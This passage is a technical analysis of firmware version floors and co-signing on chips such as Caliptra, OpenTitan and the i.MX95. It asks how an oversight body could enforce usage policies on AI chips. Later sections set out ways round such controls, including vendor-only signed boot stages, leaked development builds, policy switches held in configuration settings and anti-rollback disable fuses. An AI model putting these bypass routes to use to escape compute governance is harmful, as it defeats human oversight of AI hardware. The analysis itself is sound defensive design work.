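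For the equipment maker's own software, there is no NVIDIA value to add, and the only fuses are the equipment maker's. DRIVE OS 5.1 did not yet support this use, but Jetson Orin uses such fuses to protect the customer's configuration file. In these designs, NVIDIA assigns each component to a single owner. Its ratcheting guide does not require both parties to sign the same image, so DRIVE is an example of a shared floor without co-signing.

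### Caliptra: two signatures, one floor

Caliptra requires the vendor and the owner to sign the same firmware. The owner could be a cloud company that bought the chips for its data centres. The CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, *Caliptra*, shows what each signature covers.

A Caliptra firmware image consists of a preamble, a short header, a table of contents and the code, in that order. The preamble contains the public keys and signatures. The two parties sign only the header directly, and it contains a hash of the table of contents. The table of contents contains the security version and a hash of each piece of code.

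Both parties' signatures therefore cover the security version, though neither party signs it directly. If someone changed the version from 3 to 4, the table of contents would no longer match its hash in the header. If they then corrected the hash, the header would no longer match the signatures. Each party signs the header twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a key designed to resist quantum computers, and the ROM rejects the image if any of the four signatures fails.

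The vendor and owner share a single group of fuses for the core firmware's version. An earlier release of the design had two groups, of 32 and 128 bits, but CHIPS Alliance's *rom spec* assigns them to different pieces of firmware, not to different signers.

To raise the floor for the core firmware, the vendor and owner must both sign a release with a higher security version, and someone must then start it on the chip. Either party can prevent this by refusing to sign. But neither can accept the new release without the higher floor, because the ROM raises this floor to match the image's security version. An owner that wants the repairs in R6 but also wants to keep R5 available would have to persuade the vendor to publish those repairs under R5's security version, and both would have to sign the result.

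The chip treats the two parties' keys less equally. It has fuses for revoking individual vendor keys, but the ROM specification lists none for the owner's. The owner can instead supply a list of several keys and switch between them.

The chip also always holds a hash of the vendor's keys, but a stored hash of the owner's keys is optional. A chip designer can include fuses for it, and Caliptra then rejects any firmware that the matching owner has not signed. Without a stored hash, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image at power-on and uses it to check updates until the next shutdown. CHIPS Alliance relies on attestation in this case, so the chip reports which owner key it used and an outsider can spot the wrong one, but the chip still starts. If an oversight body took the owner's place, its signature would be required only on chips that already held a hash of its key.

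CHIPS Alliance treats the version fuses as independent of ownership, so a new owner inherits the chip's current floor. If the previous owner had run core firmware at version 10, the buyer could not run version 9, even if the buyer and the vendor both signed it. This would be useful under a usage policy, because nobody could lower the floor by selling the chip. However, a buyer also cannot lower a floor that someone else raised by mistake.

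Caliptra makes a downgrade less useful even where the floor permits it. Some of the secret keys that firmware uses depend on its security version. Firmware at version 5 can derive the keys for version 5 and below, but not for version 6. An owner who downgrades from version 6 to version 5 loses access to any data protected with a version 6 key. The owner of an AI chip might not care, since the chip could still run computations on permissive firmware without that data.

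### OpenTitan: the owner controls its own minimum

In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, the two signers never sign the same code. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the "Silicon Creator", which sets up the chip at manufacture, signs ROM_EXT, an updatable extension to the boot ROM. The "Silicon Owner" signs the next stage, BL0, and everything after it. The boot ROM checks the creator's signature on ROM_EXT, and ROM_EXT checks the owner's signature on BL0.

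BL0 has its own minimum version, which is stored in flash memory, not in fuses, according to OpenTitan's *Software APIs*. To raise it, the owner's software leaves a request in a shared area of memory and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT handles the request before it starts BL0. The request is 48 bytes long, too short to contain the 64-byte elliptic-curve signatures OpenTitan uses elsewhere, so any owner software that can write to that area can apparently request a higher minimum.

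ROM_EXT limits the damage a malicious request could do. OpenTitan's source file for this step, *rom_ext.c*, shows that ROM_EXT rejects any request that would not raise the current minimum. It then checks the two places where the chip can keep a copy of BL0, and refuses to set the minimum above the highest version it finds with a valid signature. Suppose the current minimum is 3 and the chip holds valid copies at versions 4 and 6. A request for 5 succeeds and makes the version 4 copy unusable, but a request for 7 fails because it would leave the chip with no BL0 it could run.

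The owner can probably also lower the minimum, by signing a new configuration. In OpenTitan's draft description of ownership transfer, each owner has a signed configuration file with a field that sets BL0's minimum version. The draft describes this as a way to "reset" the minimum. The owner usually unlocks the chip with one key, signs the new configuration with a second and activates it with a third. Lowering the minimum therefore takes the owner's private keys, whereas software running on the chip can raise it by itself.

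A new owner of an OpenTitan chip supplies its own configuration, so it can apparently choose a new minimum version, whereas a buyer of a Caliptra chip inherits the old one. OpenTitan's approach makes sense when each owner writes its own BL0, because one company's version numbers are unrelated to another's. It would be dangerous if BL0 contained policy firmware, because the owner could sign a configuration that allowed old releases to run again.

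OpenTitan's documents confirm a separate minimum version for the owner but not for the creator. Every ROM_EXT image must carry a marker for detecting rollback, and if the chip has two copies of ROM_EXT, the boot ROM tries the one with the higher security version first. This ordering alone would not stop a downgrade by someone who could replace both copies with old ones. A stored minimum would, but *Secure Boot* does not describe where the chip keeps one or who may raise it.

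The owner still depends on the creator, because the creator's code enforces the owner's minimum. If the creator signed a ROM_EXT that skipped the comparison, BL0's minimum would have no effect on a chip running that ROM_EXT. But the creator cannot take over a chip in use on its own. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the creator can approve a new owner for a chip that the current owner has unlocked, but it cannot unlock the chip.

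### NXP i.MX95: a separate floor for each party

The i.MX95, a processor for embedded devices, has separate floors for the chipmaker, NXP, and its customer, the equipment maker. NXP's *i.MX95 Anti-rollback Protection Example* divides the firmware into two signed packages called containers. NXP's container holds the firmware for the chip's security processor, and the equipment maker's holds the bootloader. Each container has its own version number, and the chip stores each container's minimum version in separate fuses.

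The user raises either floor by booting firmware that carries the desired version number and sending the security processor a "commit" command, which burns the matching fuses. NXP chooses the number in its own container, and NXP's signature stops the user from changing it. As with Stratix 10, the chipmaker can publish firmware with a higher number, but the user decides whether the old firmware stops working.

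NXP's numbering would not suit a version floor meant to enforce policy. NXP takes the fuse version from the major release number, which usually goes up only for large feature changes. Release 1.2.0 has fuse version 1. If release 1.2.1 fixed a security flaw in 1.2.0, its fuse version would also be 1, and the chip would still accept 1.2.0. To block 1.2.0, NXP would have to number the fix 2.0.0 or depart from its usual scheme.

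The two floors also take effect at different times. The chip refuses outdated NXP firmware whether or not the equipment maker has finished securing the device. It refuses the equipment maker's own outdated firmware only after the equipment maker has moved the device into a "closed" or "locked" state. Until then, it records a bad-version event and starts the firmware anyway. An oversight body whose floor worked like the equipment maker's would need to know that every chip had been closed or locked before its owner received it.

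### The designs compared

| Design | Who signs | Where the floor is | Who can raise it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Stratix 10 | Intel, plus the owner if it turns on co-signing | Separate key-cancellation fuses for Intel's and the owner's signatures | The device's user, by command, for both sets |
| NVIDIA DRIVE, NVIDIA's firmware | No rule that both parties sign the same image | One floor, the sum of NVIDIA's factory value and the equipment maker's fuses | NVIDIA before sale; afterwards boot software, if the equipment maker has opted in and installed a newer release |
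| NVIDIA Jetson Orin, customer's configuration file | No rule that both parties sign the same file | The customer's fuses only | Boot software, after the customer has opted in and installed a newer file |
| Caliptra, core firmware | Vendor and owner both sign the same header | One shared group of fuses | Boot ROM, when someone starts a newer release that both have signed |
| OpenTitan | Creator signs ROM_EXT; owner signs BL0 and later stages | Owner's minimum for BL0 in flash; no stored minimum confirmed for ROM_EXT | The owner's software, by request at the next restart; the owner's signed configuration can also reset it |
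| NXP i.MX95 | NXP and the equipment maker each sign their own container | Separate fuses for each container | The device's user, by command, for both |

### Why a customer is a poor stand-in for an oversight body

The second party in all these designs is a customer that holds the device or has built it into a product. An oversight body would hold only a signing key, and the chips would sit in other companies' data centres, so it could not send a commit command to an i.MX95 or burn the opt-in fuse on a DRIVE computer. It would be more like the chipmaker, which can put a higher number in a signed release but must wait for someone else to install it or burn the fuses. In all these designs, the chipmaker's documented procedure for raising the floor on a chip it has already sold requires the holder's cooperation.

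Intel, NVIDIA and NXP can reasonably let the customer decide when to block old firmware, because the customer also wants the protection. A carmaker, for example, puts its own vehicles at risk if it leaves an old release usable. Under a usage policy, however, the chip's holder is the party most likely to want the old firmware, and it would also control the step that blocks it.

Customers can also decline to be second signers, or hand the role to someone else. Co-signing is optional on Stratix 10, and OpenTitan lets an owner replace its keys with a buyer's. An oversight body would need its key to be in every chip from the start and to stay there through every resale. OpenTitan's "fixed owner" mode comes closer to this, because the manufacturer installs one owner's keys and disables later transfers.

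But placing the oversight body in the owner's role would leave no role for the company that owns the chip. A cloud provider that now uses the second signature to control which updates reach its machines would lose that control, unless the vendor designed a chip that checks three signatures. The oversight body's key would also cover far more chips than any one customer's. A carmaker that loses its signing key can no longer update its own vehicles, but if an oversight body lost its key, no owner of that model of chip could install another update, even an urgent security fix, unless the chip already held a spare key.

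## Which signer should be able to raise the floor

On chips that already have two signers, the right to raise the floor is assigned for commercial convenience, usually to the customer. The designers of a co-signed AI chip would have to assign it deliberately, because a vendor and an oversight body will sometimes disagree about whether an old release should stay usable. No published proposal appears to analyze this choice in detail, so the comparison of five rules below and the limits on raising the floor proposed after it are original analysis. The facts about particular products come from the sources named with them.

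The rule for raising the floor determines whose signature the chip requires on an order to raise it. Someone must also deliver the order to the chip, normally the chip's holder, who may prefer not to. The comparison starts by assuming that every valid order reaches the chip, so that the choice of signer can be considered separately from delivery.

### An acceptance rule with two floors

So far, each release has had one security version and each chip one floor. Each signer could instead have its own. The signed image would carry a vendor version and an oversight version, and the chip would store a vendor floor and an oversight floor. An image would run only if it met four conditions:

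1. The vendor's signature is valid.
2. The oversight body's signature is valid.
3. The image's vendor version is at least the vendor floor.
4. The image's oversight version is at least the oversight floor.

If *v* and *o* are the image's two versions, and *V* and *O* are the two floors, the rule is:

accept = (vendor signature valid) ∧ (oversight signature valid) ∧ (*v* ≥ *V*) ∧ (*o* ≥ *O*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Here both floors apply to the same image, whereas each of the two floors on NXP's i.MX95 covers a different package of code.

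For example, suppose the vendor keeps the earlier security versions of the six releases as its own numbers. The oversight body raises its number only when the policy code improves, so it gives R3 and R4 the number 1 and R5 and R6 the number 2. R1 and R2 have no oversight signature, so the chip refuses them whatever the floors are.

| Release | Vendor version | Oversight version | *V* = 2, *O* = 1 | *V* = 2, *O* = 2 | *V* = 4, *O* = 2 |
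|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 1 | None | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| R3, R4 | 2 | 1 | Boot | Refused | Refused |
| R5 | 3 | 2 | Boots | Boots | Refused |
| R6 | 4 | 2 | Boots | Boots | Boots |

The oversight body can retire R3 and R4 by raising its floor to 2, even if the vendor does nothing. R5 and R6 enforce the policy equally well, so the oversight body has no reason to prefer R6 and gives both the same number. Either party can withdraw a release by raising its own floor, and the other party cannot prevent it.

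### Five rules compared

The other four rules use a single floor and differ in whose signature the chip requires on an order to raise it. In the table, a hostile signer could be an organisation acting in bad faith or a thief who has stolen its key. An absent signer has closed, lost its key or stopped answering. The table covers the case where nothing limits how far the floor can rise in one step.

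| Rule | Who can raise | Who can block a raise | What a hostile signer can do | If a signer is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | The two together | Either | Keep a flawed release usable | The floor stays where it is |
| Either alone | Vendor or oversight body | Nobody | Set the floor above every release | The other can still raise it |
| Vendor alone | Vendor | Vendor, by not acting | Vendor: keep a flawed release usable, or set the floor above every release. Oversight body: nothing | Without the vendor, the floor stays where it is |
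| Oversight body alone | Oversight body | Oversight body, by not acting | The same, with the roles reversed | Without the oversight body, the floor stays where it is |
| Separate floors | Each raises its own | Nobody | Set its own floor above every release | The other can still raise its own |

Suppose R5 closes the licensing hole in R3 and R4, and the oversight body wants to block both old releases. The vendor refuses. It may be acting in good faith, since a large customer may have spent months testing its systems on R3 and asked for more time.

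If both must agree, or if the vendor alone decides, R3 and R4 remain usable. The oversight body can threaten to stop signing new releases, but that would also hurt customers who have already moved to R5. It cannot pressure R3's users by refusing them licences, because the hole in R3 lets them run without one. Under the other three rules, the oversight body retires R3 and R4 itself by raising the shared floor from 2 to 3 or, with separate floors, its own floor from 1 to 2.

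The vendor may also want to block an old release. Suppose R3 has a second flaw, which lets an intruder steal customers' data but doesn't affect licensing, and the oversight body has lost its funding and closed. If raising the floor requires the oversight body's signature, the vendor cannot block R3, and an intruder can keep reinstalling it. The vendor can protect its customers if either party can raise the floor alone, or if each party has its own floor.

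Raising the floor is riskier under every rule when a signer is absent, because nobody can publish a new co-signed release. If the oversight body closed after signing R6 and the vendor raised the floor to 4, owners could run only R6, and nobody could fix the bug that halts long jobs.

Separate floors have much the same effect as a shared floor that either party can raise, since each party can retire releases alone. Their practical advantages are that each signer numbers releases for its own purposes and uses up only its own fuses, and that anyone who can read both floors can tell which party raised each one. The chip needs a second group of fuses, which is practical to include if the designers plan for it but impossible to add later.

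### Why raising looks harmless

There is a simple argument for letting either party raise the floor:

1. The oversight body's signature exists to keep permissive firmware off the chip.
2. Raising the floor removes releases from the set that the chip accepts and never adds one.
3. So a raise cannot bring permissive firmware back.
4. A veto over raises would therefore protect nobody, and either party should be free to make one.

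Unlike raising a floor, lowering it could readmit R3, which is a good reason to make lowering impossible. The argument rests on the assumption that raising a floor is safe.

The second step works because any release that meets a higher floor also meets a lower one. But it holds only if the authority to raise the floor covers only the floor's own fuses. A signer with a general right to burn fuses would have far more power. Caliptra, for example, has a fuse that turns off the version check, and CHIPS Alliance lists it among the fuses that can be burned during manufacture or in the field. Burning it would readmit every old release that still had valid signatures. CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to set it on production devices and recommends that the ROM enforce this.

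The third step is true when the floor is raised but can fail later, because the fuses can run out. Suppose a component has fuses for a maximum floor of 8, and the vendor, acting alone, raises the floor straight to 8. The raise doesn't allow any permissive firmware at the time, but the floor can't be raised again to exclude a later release that turns out to have a licensing hole. A vendor that wanted to be free of version floors could therefore use up the fuses.

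The fourth step leaves out the owner, for whom removing releases is harmless only while at least one usable release remains. If the newest release is at version 4 and someone sets the floor to 5, the chip won't accept any existing release.

### Raising as a power to disable

When firmware fails the version check on a DRIVE computer, the boot code tries an alternate copy or puts the device into recovery mode, according to NVIDIA's 5.1 guide. NVIDIA says that on the later DRIVE OS 7.0.3, a failed check causes a system reset or a boot failure. An alternate copy does not help if the floor is higher than the version of every existing release.

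CHIPS Alliance notes that nobody can undo a mistaken raise of the floor, but that the chip will still run a new release with a high enough version. On a co-signed chip, both parties would have to sign that release, so a party that raises the floor too far and then refuses to sign can keep the chips out of use for as long as it likes.

Refusing to sign is much less damaging on its own. If the oversight body stopped signing, owners could continue to run R5 and R6, though without further repairs. The right to raise the floor without limit would also let it stop releases that already work. A thief with one stolen key could then disable every chip of the same model whose owner could be tricked into passing on the order.

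Designers of software repositories have dealt with a similar problem. The Update Framework is an open design for protecting software updates, and its *Security* page lists the fast-forward attack among the threats it has to withstand. An attacker raises the version numbers in a repository's records far above their true values, so the user's software rejects genuine updates as rollbacks. If the number format has a maximum, the attacker can choose a number so high that no later update can exceed it.

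In *Mercury* (2017), Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos explain how the attack works in a repository that publishes a signed list of every project's current version. A user's package manager, the program that installs software, keeps the last list it received. Suppose a project is at version 2, and an attacker who has broken into the repository signs a list that puts the project at version 1,000. The attacker cannot alter the project's own file, because the developer signed it, so that file still gives version 2. The package manager finds 2 where it expected 1,000 and refuses to install anything from the project.

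Kuppusamy and colleagues call this the opposite of a rollback attack and consider it much less severe. It only blocks an installation, and an attacker who controls the repository could do that anyway by not sending files. The repository's administrators can also recover by restoring the records from an offline backup, replacing the stolen signing keys and giving each user a new list. They authorize the replacements with a group of keys that they keep offline. In the researchers' test on Python's package repository, each user had to download about 320 kilobytes for the recovery.

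Setting a version floor in fuses too high is more serious than a fast-forward attack on a repository. It stops a chip from starting the firmware it already has, whereas the attack leaves installed programs running. Nobody can restore the burned fuses either, while administrators can replace a repository's list.

A stronger reply is that a right to raise the floor would add little to the power of some oversight bodies, which could already disable chips. Under offline licensing, a regulator can halt a chip by not issuing its next licence. But it can do this to a single chip and reverse it by issuing a new licence. An order to raise the floor could apply to every chip of a model, and undoing the damage would take a new release and the other party's signature. The vendor has no licensing power, so an unlimited right to raise the floor would give it a new way to stop its customers' machines.

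Precautions proposed for deliberate off-switches would also suit a key that authorises raises to the floor. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip, each of which stops performing some essential task unless it has recently received a signed authorisation. One of his security goals is that nobody should be able to use the circuits to block legitimate work. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorising keys would permanently disable the chips, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. He also suggests guarding against theft by requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key, and by giving different batches of chips different keys. If ten equal-sized batches had separate keys, a thief with one key could raise the floor on only a tenth of the chips.

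### Limiting how far a raise can go

The danger comes from floors that no available release can meet, so the obvious remedy is to forbid a chip from raising its floor above the version of a release it has already authenticated. If the chip holds a release at version *m* that both parties signed, and never raises the floor above *m*, that release will always pass the version check.

Caliptra follows this principle for its core firmware. CHIPS Alliance allows only authenticated images to trigger a raise, so neither party can raise the floor above the version of a release that both have signed.

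For individual components, Caliptra instead rejects any manifest entry whose requested minimum version is higher than its current version. For example, it rejects an entry that lists a component at version 4 and requests a minimum of 5.

But this test compares two numbers in the same manifest, so it does not prove that the component on the chip has the stated version. The signers could state a current version of 8 for a component that is at version 4, and request a floor of 8. During an update, Caliptra's running firmware can extract the version from the component itself and reject the update if the versions differ, but only if the chip's designer has supplied code to read that component's format. The ROM burns the fuses from the manifest alone, so protection against an honest mistake in the manifest depends on this optional check.

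Both parties' signatures must cover the code as well as the version number. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* defines a format for the chip's other firmware in which both parties sign the part that normally includes the security version. A second part lists the hashes of the firmware images, and the chip checks the vendor's signature on that list only if a flag is set. Otherwise, the owner's signature is enough. A limit on raising the floor would be weak if both parties had approved the version number but only one had approved the code.

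#### Commands that burn fuses directly

A separate command to burn fuses need not have such a limit. An authentic command could still request a floor of 128 when the newest release is at version 4, because authentication only verifies who sent the command.

CHIPS Alliance's main Caliptra specification allows commands of this kind. It requires chips to support burning certain fuses after sale, including those for the firmware's version. It also requires them to check that each such request is authorised, to prevent attacks that put the chip out of service, but it lets the chipmaker design that check. The separate anti-rollback specification closes this gap for chips that include Caliptra's own microcontroller, because only the ROM burns version fuses on those chips. A chipmaker that uses Caliptra Core without the microcontroller has to build its own safeguard.

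Some designs also let ordinary firmware burn the fuses. Microchip describes its 255-step counter as programmable by firmware, so a bug in that firmware could let an intruder raise the floor without either signer's key.

Some DRIVE computers address this risk by locking fuse programming before the operating system starts. NVIDIA says the lock is meant to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting", where ratcheting means raising the floor. The lock limits when software can burn the fuses, but it doesn't limit how high the floor can go while the bootloader is still in control.

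A second precaution limits how high the floor can rise. When a DRIVE computer holds two copies of MB1, its first boot firmware, the bootloader raises the floor only to the lower of their versions, much as Jetson does with its configuration file. If one copy were R5 and the other R6, the floor could not rise above 3, and the owner could still start either. This is safer than Caliptra's rule for core firmware, under which the ROM raises the floor before the new firmware has run, because a release can pass every signature check and still crash.

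#### The owner's veto

NVIDIA's precaution has a serious drawback under a usage policy, because an owner who wanted to keep R3 could install R5 as one copy, leave R3 as the other, and hold the floor at 2 indefinitely. Caliptra's rule gives the owner a weaker veto, because the owner can prevent the raise by never starting R5. Any limit that depends on what firmware is on the chip lets the owner influence the floor by choosing what to install.

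An oversight body could reduce this problem by attaching proof to its order that both parties have approved a release that meets the new floor. On a chip with Caliptra's image format, R5's signed header and table of contents would be enough for the chip to check, without installing R5, that both parties had approved it at version 3. The chip could then raise the floor to 3. But a chip that held only R3 would stop at its next start until its owner obtained R5, and a vendor in dispute with the oversight body might be slow to supply it.

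Sending all of R5 with the order would be better. The chip would authenticate the image and store it before burning any fuses, so it would always have an image to run. The owner could still refuse to pass on the order, but could not accept it and then use an old copy in storage to stop the floor from rising.

#### A ceiling on version numbers

Caliptra also has a fuse value that CHIPS Alliance describes as the "maximum allowed SoC manifest SVN", which implies that Caliptra rejects a manifest with a higher version number. Neither the anti-rollback specification nor CHIPS Alliance's fuse reference describes this check or explains whether a value of zero means no limit. The fuse reference shows only the microcontroller's ROM copying the value into a register for Caliptra Core.

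If the maximum works as its name implies, it also caps the floor, because the floor follows the version of an accepted manifest. Two signers could use it to limit how quickly the counter is used up. With 128 steps available and a maximum of 40, a pair of mistaken signatures could use up at most 40 steps, leaving 88 for later. The maximum would have to be raised as genuine releases approached it, and a party that controlled it alone could block the other's releases by refusing to raise it. Changing it should therefore require both signatures.

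#### Applying the limit to two floors

If each signer has its own floor, the chip must find a release that would meet both floors before it raises either one. Suppose the vendor had built R6 in a hurry from R4's code, so that it still had the licensing hole, and the oversight body had signed it as a stopgap with oversight version 1. The vendor could raise its floor to 4, since R6 would pass, and the oversight body could raise its own to 2, since R5 would pass. But R5 would then fail the vendor's floor and R6 would fail the oversight body's, so the chip would accept no release at all.

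Both signatures should also cover both version numbers. Otherwise, the vendor could relabel R3 with a very high vendor version and raise its floor to match. R3 would then be the only release the chip accepted, and the limit would prevent the oversight body from retiring it.

### The case for each signer

The vendor has a good claim to control the floor because it knows the code. Retiring a release can have effects that an outsider would miss. On DRIVE computers, for example, NVIDIA uses one group of fuses for both MB1 and the firmware for a sleep mode called SC7. Raising the floor to retire an old MB1 would also retire old versions of the sleep firmware, so whoever raises it has to know whether both are ready for the change. The vendor also knows which releases its customers use, and has tested them on different batches of chips.

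The vendor also bears most of the immediate consequences of a mistake. If a raise leaves customers with firmware that halts their jobs, they will call the vendor, and some will make warranty claims. An oversight body that bears none of these consequences may retire old releases too readily. It could require a raise for every small improvement in the policy code, leaving owners with no earlier release to return to when a new one fails.

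The oversight body has a claim to raise the floor because the return of old firmware would damage the policy it exists to uphold. Customers running R3 without licences do the vendor no direct harm, and some may buy more chips because they can. It would be odd to require the oversight body's signature on every new release but give it no power over an old one that defeats the policy. Retiring R3 also takes less technical knowledge than writing R5. The oversight body must know that R3 has a hole and that R5 is an adequate replacement, and it should have examined R5 before signing it.

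The vendor's knowledge is a strong reason to consult it, but not to give it a veto. The vendor can explain its objections before the oversight body acts, and the two could agree on a notice period that lets customers test the replacement firmware. A chip without a trusted clock could not enforce that period, so it would depend on their agreement. The vendor's worry about disabled machines is more serious, but a limit on raising the floor would address most of it.

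With such a limit, separate floors are the best of the five rules. Each party could raise its own floor alone, as long as at least one release that both had signed and the chip had authenticated still met both floors. The oversight body could retire R3 over the vendor's objection, and the vendor could retire an insecure release if the oversight body had closed. Neither could use up the other's counter.

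This arrangement also fits Petrie and Aarne's proposal that different updates could need different approvers, since raising the floor would need one signature while new code needs two. They also require that outsiders be able to trust that their guarantee processor has no back door for secret control. An unlimited right to raise the floor would come close to such a back door, even if it were public, because its holder could stop the chips without anyone else's consent.

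Even with the limit, a hostile vendor could raise its floor to 4, leaving owners with only R6 and its halting bug. To prevent that, the chip could require two acceptable releases to remain instead of one, but only R5 and R6 enforce the policy properly, and a newer policy may have just one such release. Requiring a second would then force the oversight body to leave a flawed release in use. For firmware meant to enforce a policy, one release is the better minimum, provided both parties test it thoroughly before they sign.

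If a chip has only enough fuses for one floor, the nearest substitute is to let either party raise it, up to the highest version that both have signed and the chip has authenticated. The oversight body could then raise the floor to 3 as soon as R5 was available. The choice of the shared version number would matter more under this rule, because a vendor could keep R3 from being blocked by insisting that R5 keep version 2. The oversight body would have to notice this before signing R5, because afterwards it would have no higher version to raise the floor to.

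## Whether the vendor could restore permissive firmware alone

The right to raise the floor is worth little to the oversight body if the vendor can put firmware without the policy back on the chips by itself. The argument that it cannot has five premises:

1. Every image that boots carries both signatures.
2. Every co-signed image at or above the floor enforces the policy.
3. Nobody can lower the floor or make the chip ignore it.
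4. An image's security version reflects what its code does.
5. The code that makes these checks is outside the vendor's sole control.

If all five hold, every old permissive release either lacks the second signature or falls below the minimum version, and the chip accepts a new one only if the oversight body signs it. The version number has to reflect the code because the chip compares only the number. The vendor must not control the checking code because it could then leave out any of the checks. The result also depends on the chip having held the oversight body's key since manufacture.

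### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA put a usage limit on its own graphics cards in 2021. It was the only signer, so the case shows how such a limit can disappear when nobody else has to agree.

In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that it had limited to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up scarce cards, and NVIDIA wanted more cards to reach gamers. The limit depended partly on the driver, the software on the host computer that controls the card. NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

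Within weeks, NVIDIA removed much of the limit by accident. In March it released beta driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that two technology websites had found the card could mine at full speed with this driver. An NVIDIA spokesman confirmed the mistake to TechRadar, explaining that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). NVIDIA withdrew the driver.

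Withdrawing the driver did not help with cards already sold. The cards accepted it because it had NVIDIA's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date. Smith concluded that miners could use it indefinitely, because too many people had copies for NVIDIA to stop them sharing it. But the failure was only partial. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

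NVIDIA then changed the cards it had not yet sold. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would need driver 466.27 or later. NVIDIA did not explain how the new cards would exclude the faulty driver. Smith guessed that NVIDIA had burned an eFuse to block older card firmware, so that the newer firmware could require a newer driver. DV Hardware's *GeForce 466.27 WHQL needed for new RTX 3060 cards* attributed the change to a new device ID, the number by which a driver recognises a card. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Could Get GA106-302 GPU Revision* relayed a report that a revised chip would be incompatible with driver 470.05. All three explanations could be true at once.

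Later in May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to three other models. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that their updated firmware required driver 466.71 or later. NVIDIA promised in its announcement, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that the change would affect only newly made cards. None of these reports describes a step that stopped the RTX 3060s already sold from running driver 470.05.

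In October 2022 NVIDIA removed the cryptocurrency-mining limit on its RTX 30-series GPUs with an ordinary driver release. When PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti, the new driver raised its mining rate from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations per second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*). The release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Ethereum had stopped using mining by then, so the limit had little purpose. But NVIDIA needed no one's permission to remove it, and a vendor that was the only signer could remove a government's usage policy in the same way.

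### Code that needs only the vendor's signature

Chips sold before co-signing began have a boot ROM that checks only for the vendor's signature and cannot be changed, so the premise that every image carries both signatures is false for them. Raising the minimum version to 2 would block R1 and R2, but the vendor could sign a new permissive release at version 5 and these chips would run it. Only replacing the chips would fully solve the problem, so the policy depends on the vendor's good faith until the old ones wear out.

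A chip designed for co-signing could still have a gap, because an AI processor runs several pieces of firmware, often on several small processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how NVIDIA's Ampere chips start. A boot ROM checks a program called Booter, which then checks and starts GSP-RM, the main management firmware. Booter runs at the highest of three security levels, which gives it access to almost everything on the chip.

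Suppose a similar chip has its licence check in the management firmware. Booter requires both signatures on that firmware, but the boot ROM requires only the vendor's signature on Booter. The vendor could then sign a new Booter that ignored the second signature, and the chip would start management firmware that lacked the licence check. The same problem could arise on the newer Hopper and Blackwell chips, where the boot ROM still relies on other firmware to check the management firmware.

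To close the gap, the chip must require both signatures on all code that runs after the boot ROM and before the policy firmware, and on firmware for any other processor that could alter the policy firmware while it runs. This would include a power-management controller if it could write to the memory that holds the licence meter.

This gives the oversight body more code to review, including urgent fixes to parts that have little to do with the policy. Hardware barriers between processors would reduce the review work. NVIDIA's small processors already have a protection unit that controls their direct access to outside memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The oversight body would still depend on the vendor for a complete list of the processors on the chip and what each one can access.

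### Co-signed releases that fail to enforce the policy

Some releases with both signatures may still let the owner avoid the policy, as R3 and R4 do on any chip with a floor of 2. The vendor can publish R3 again without a new signature, because the old file already carries both. The vendor wrote the code, so it will often be the first to learn of a flaw, and it can tell customers without telling the oversight body.

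The remedy is to raise the floor to 3 as soon as R5 is ready. The oversight body could also require the vendor to report any flaw that affects the policy. But R3 stays usable on each chip until that chip's floor rises, and neither measure would deal with a flaw that only the vendor knows about. The vendor, or a dishonest employee, might have put it there on purpose.

The limit on the RTX 3060 failed in a different way, because a new release contained development code. Smith noted in reply to a reader that every driver for the card before 470.05 had included the limit, so blocking older drivers would not have helped. Vendors need such code because engineers sometimes have to turn a feature off to find out whether it is causing a fault. If the oversight body signed a build containing it for general use, every chip of that model could run without a licence.

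The oversight body could instead sign development builds that list the identities of the chips allowed to run them. The boot code would reject these builds on any other chip, so a leaked copy would be useless to ordinary owners. This depends on each chip having an identity that nobody can change, which Petrie's licences already require. The listed chips would also be free of the policy, so the vendor would have to account for them and keep them in its own laboratories.

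A release might also enforce the policy only in some configurations. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, Hopper and Blackwell chips have a system for changing certain settings, including the confidential-computing mode and the links between processors, without new firmware. The chip can store a setting and apply it at later starts. If a vendor made licensing one of these settings, it could switch the policy off without a new image or signature. The oversight body would therefore have to review both the policy code and every setting that affects it.

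### Ways around the floor

#### The anti-rollback disable fuse

Burning the fuse that turns off Caliptra's version check also stops the chip from raising its minimum firmware version. Unlike most security fuses, this one removes protection when burned, a design that CHIPS Alliance kept for compatibility with earlier versions of Caliptra. The fuse is meant for development and manufacturing, when engineers may need to switch between older and newer releases.

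On a chip that requires both signatures, burning the fuse would permanently bring back R3 and R4, but not R1 or R2.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* puts this fuse in a group that the manufacturer programs before the chip enters production use. The manufacturer can then lock the group so that nobody can change its fuses. If it does so with the disable fuse unburned, neither the vendor nor the chip's holder can later turn off the version check. But manufacturers don't have to follow the guide to use the Caliptra trademark, so a manufacturer could leave the group unlocked.

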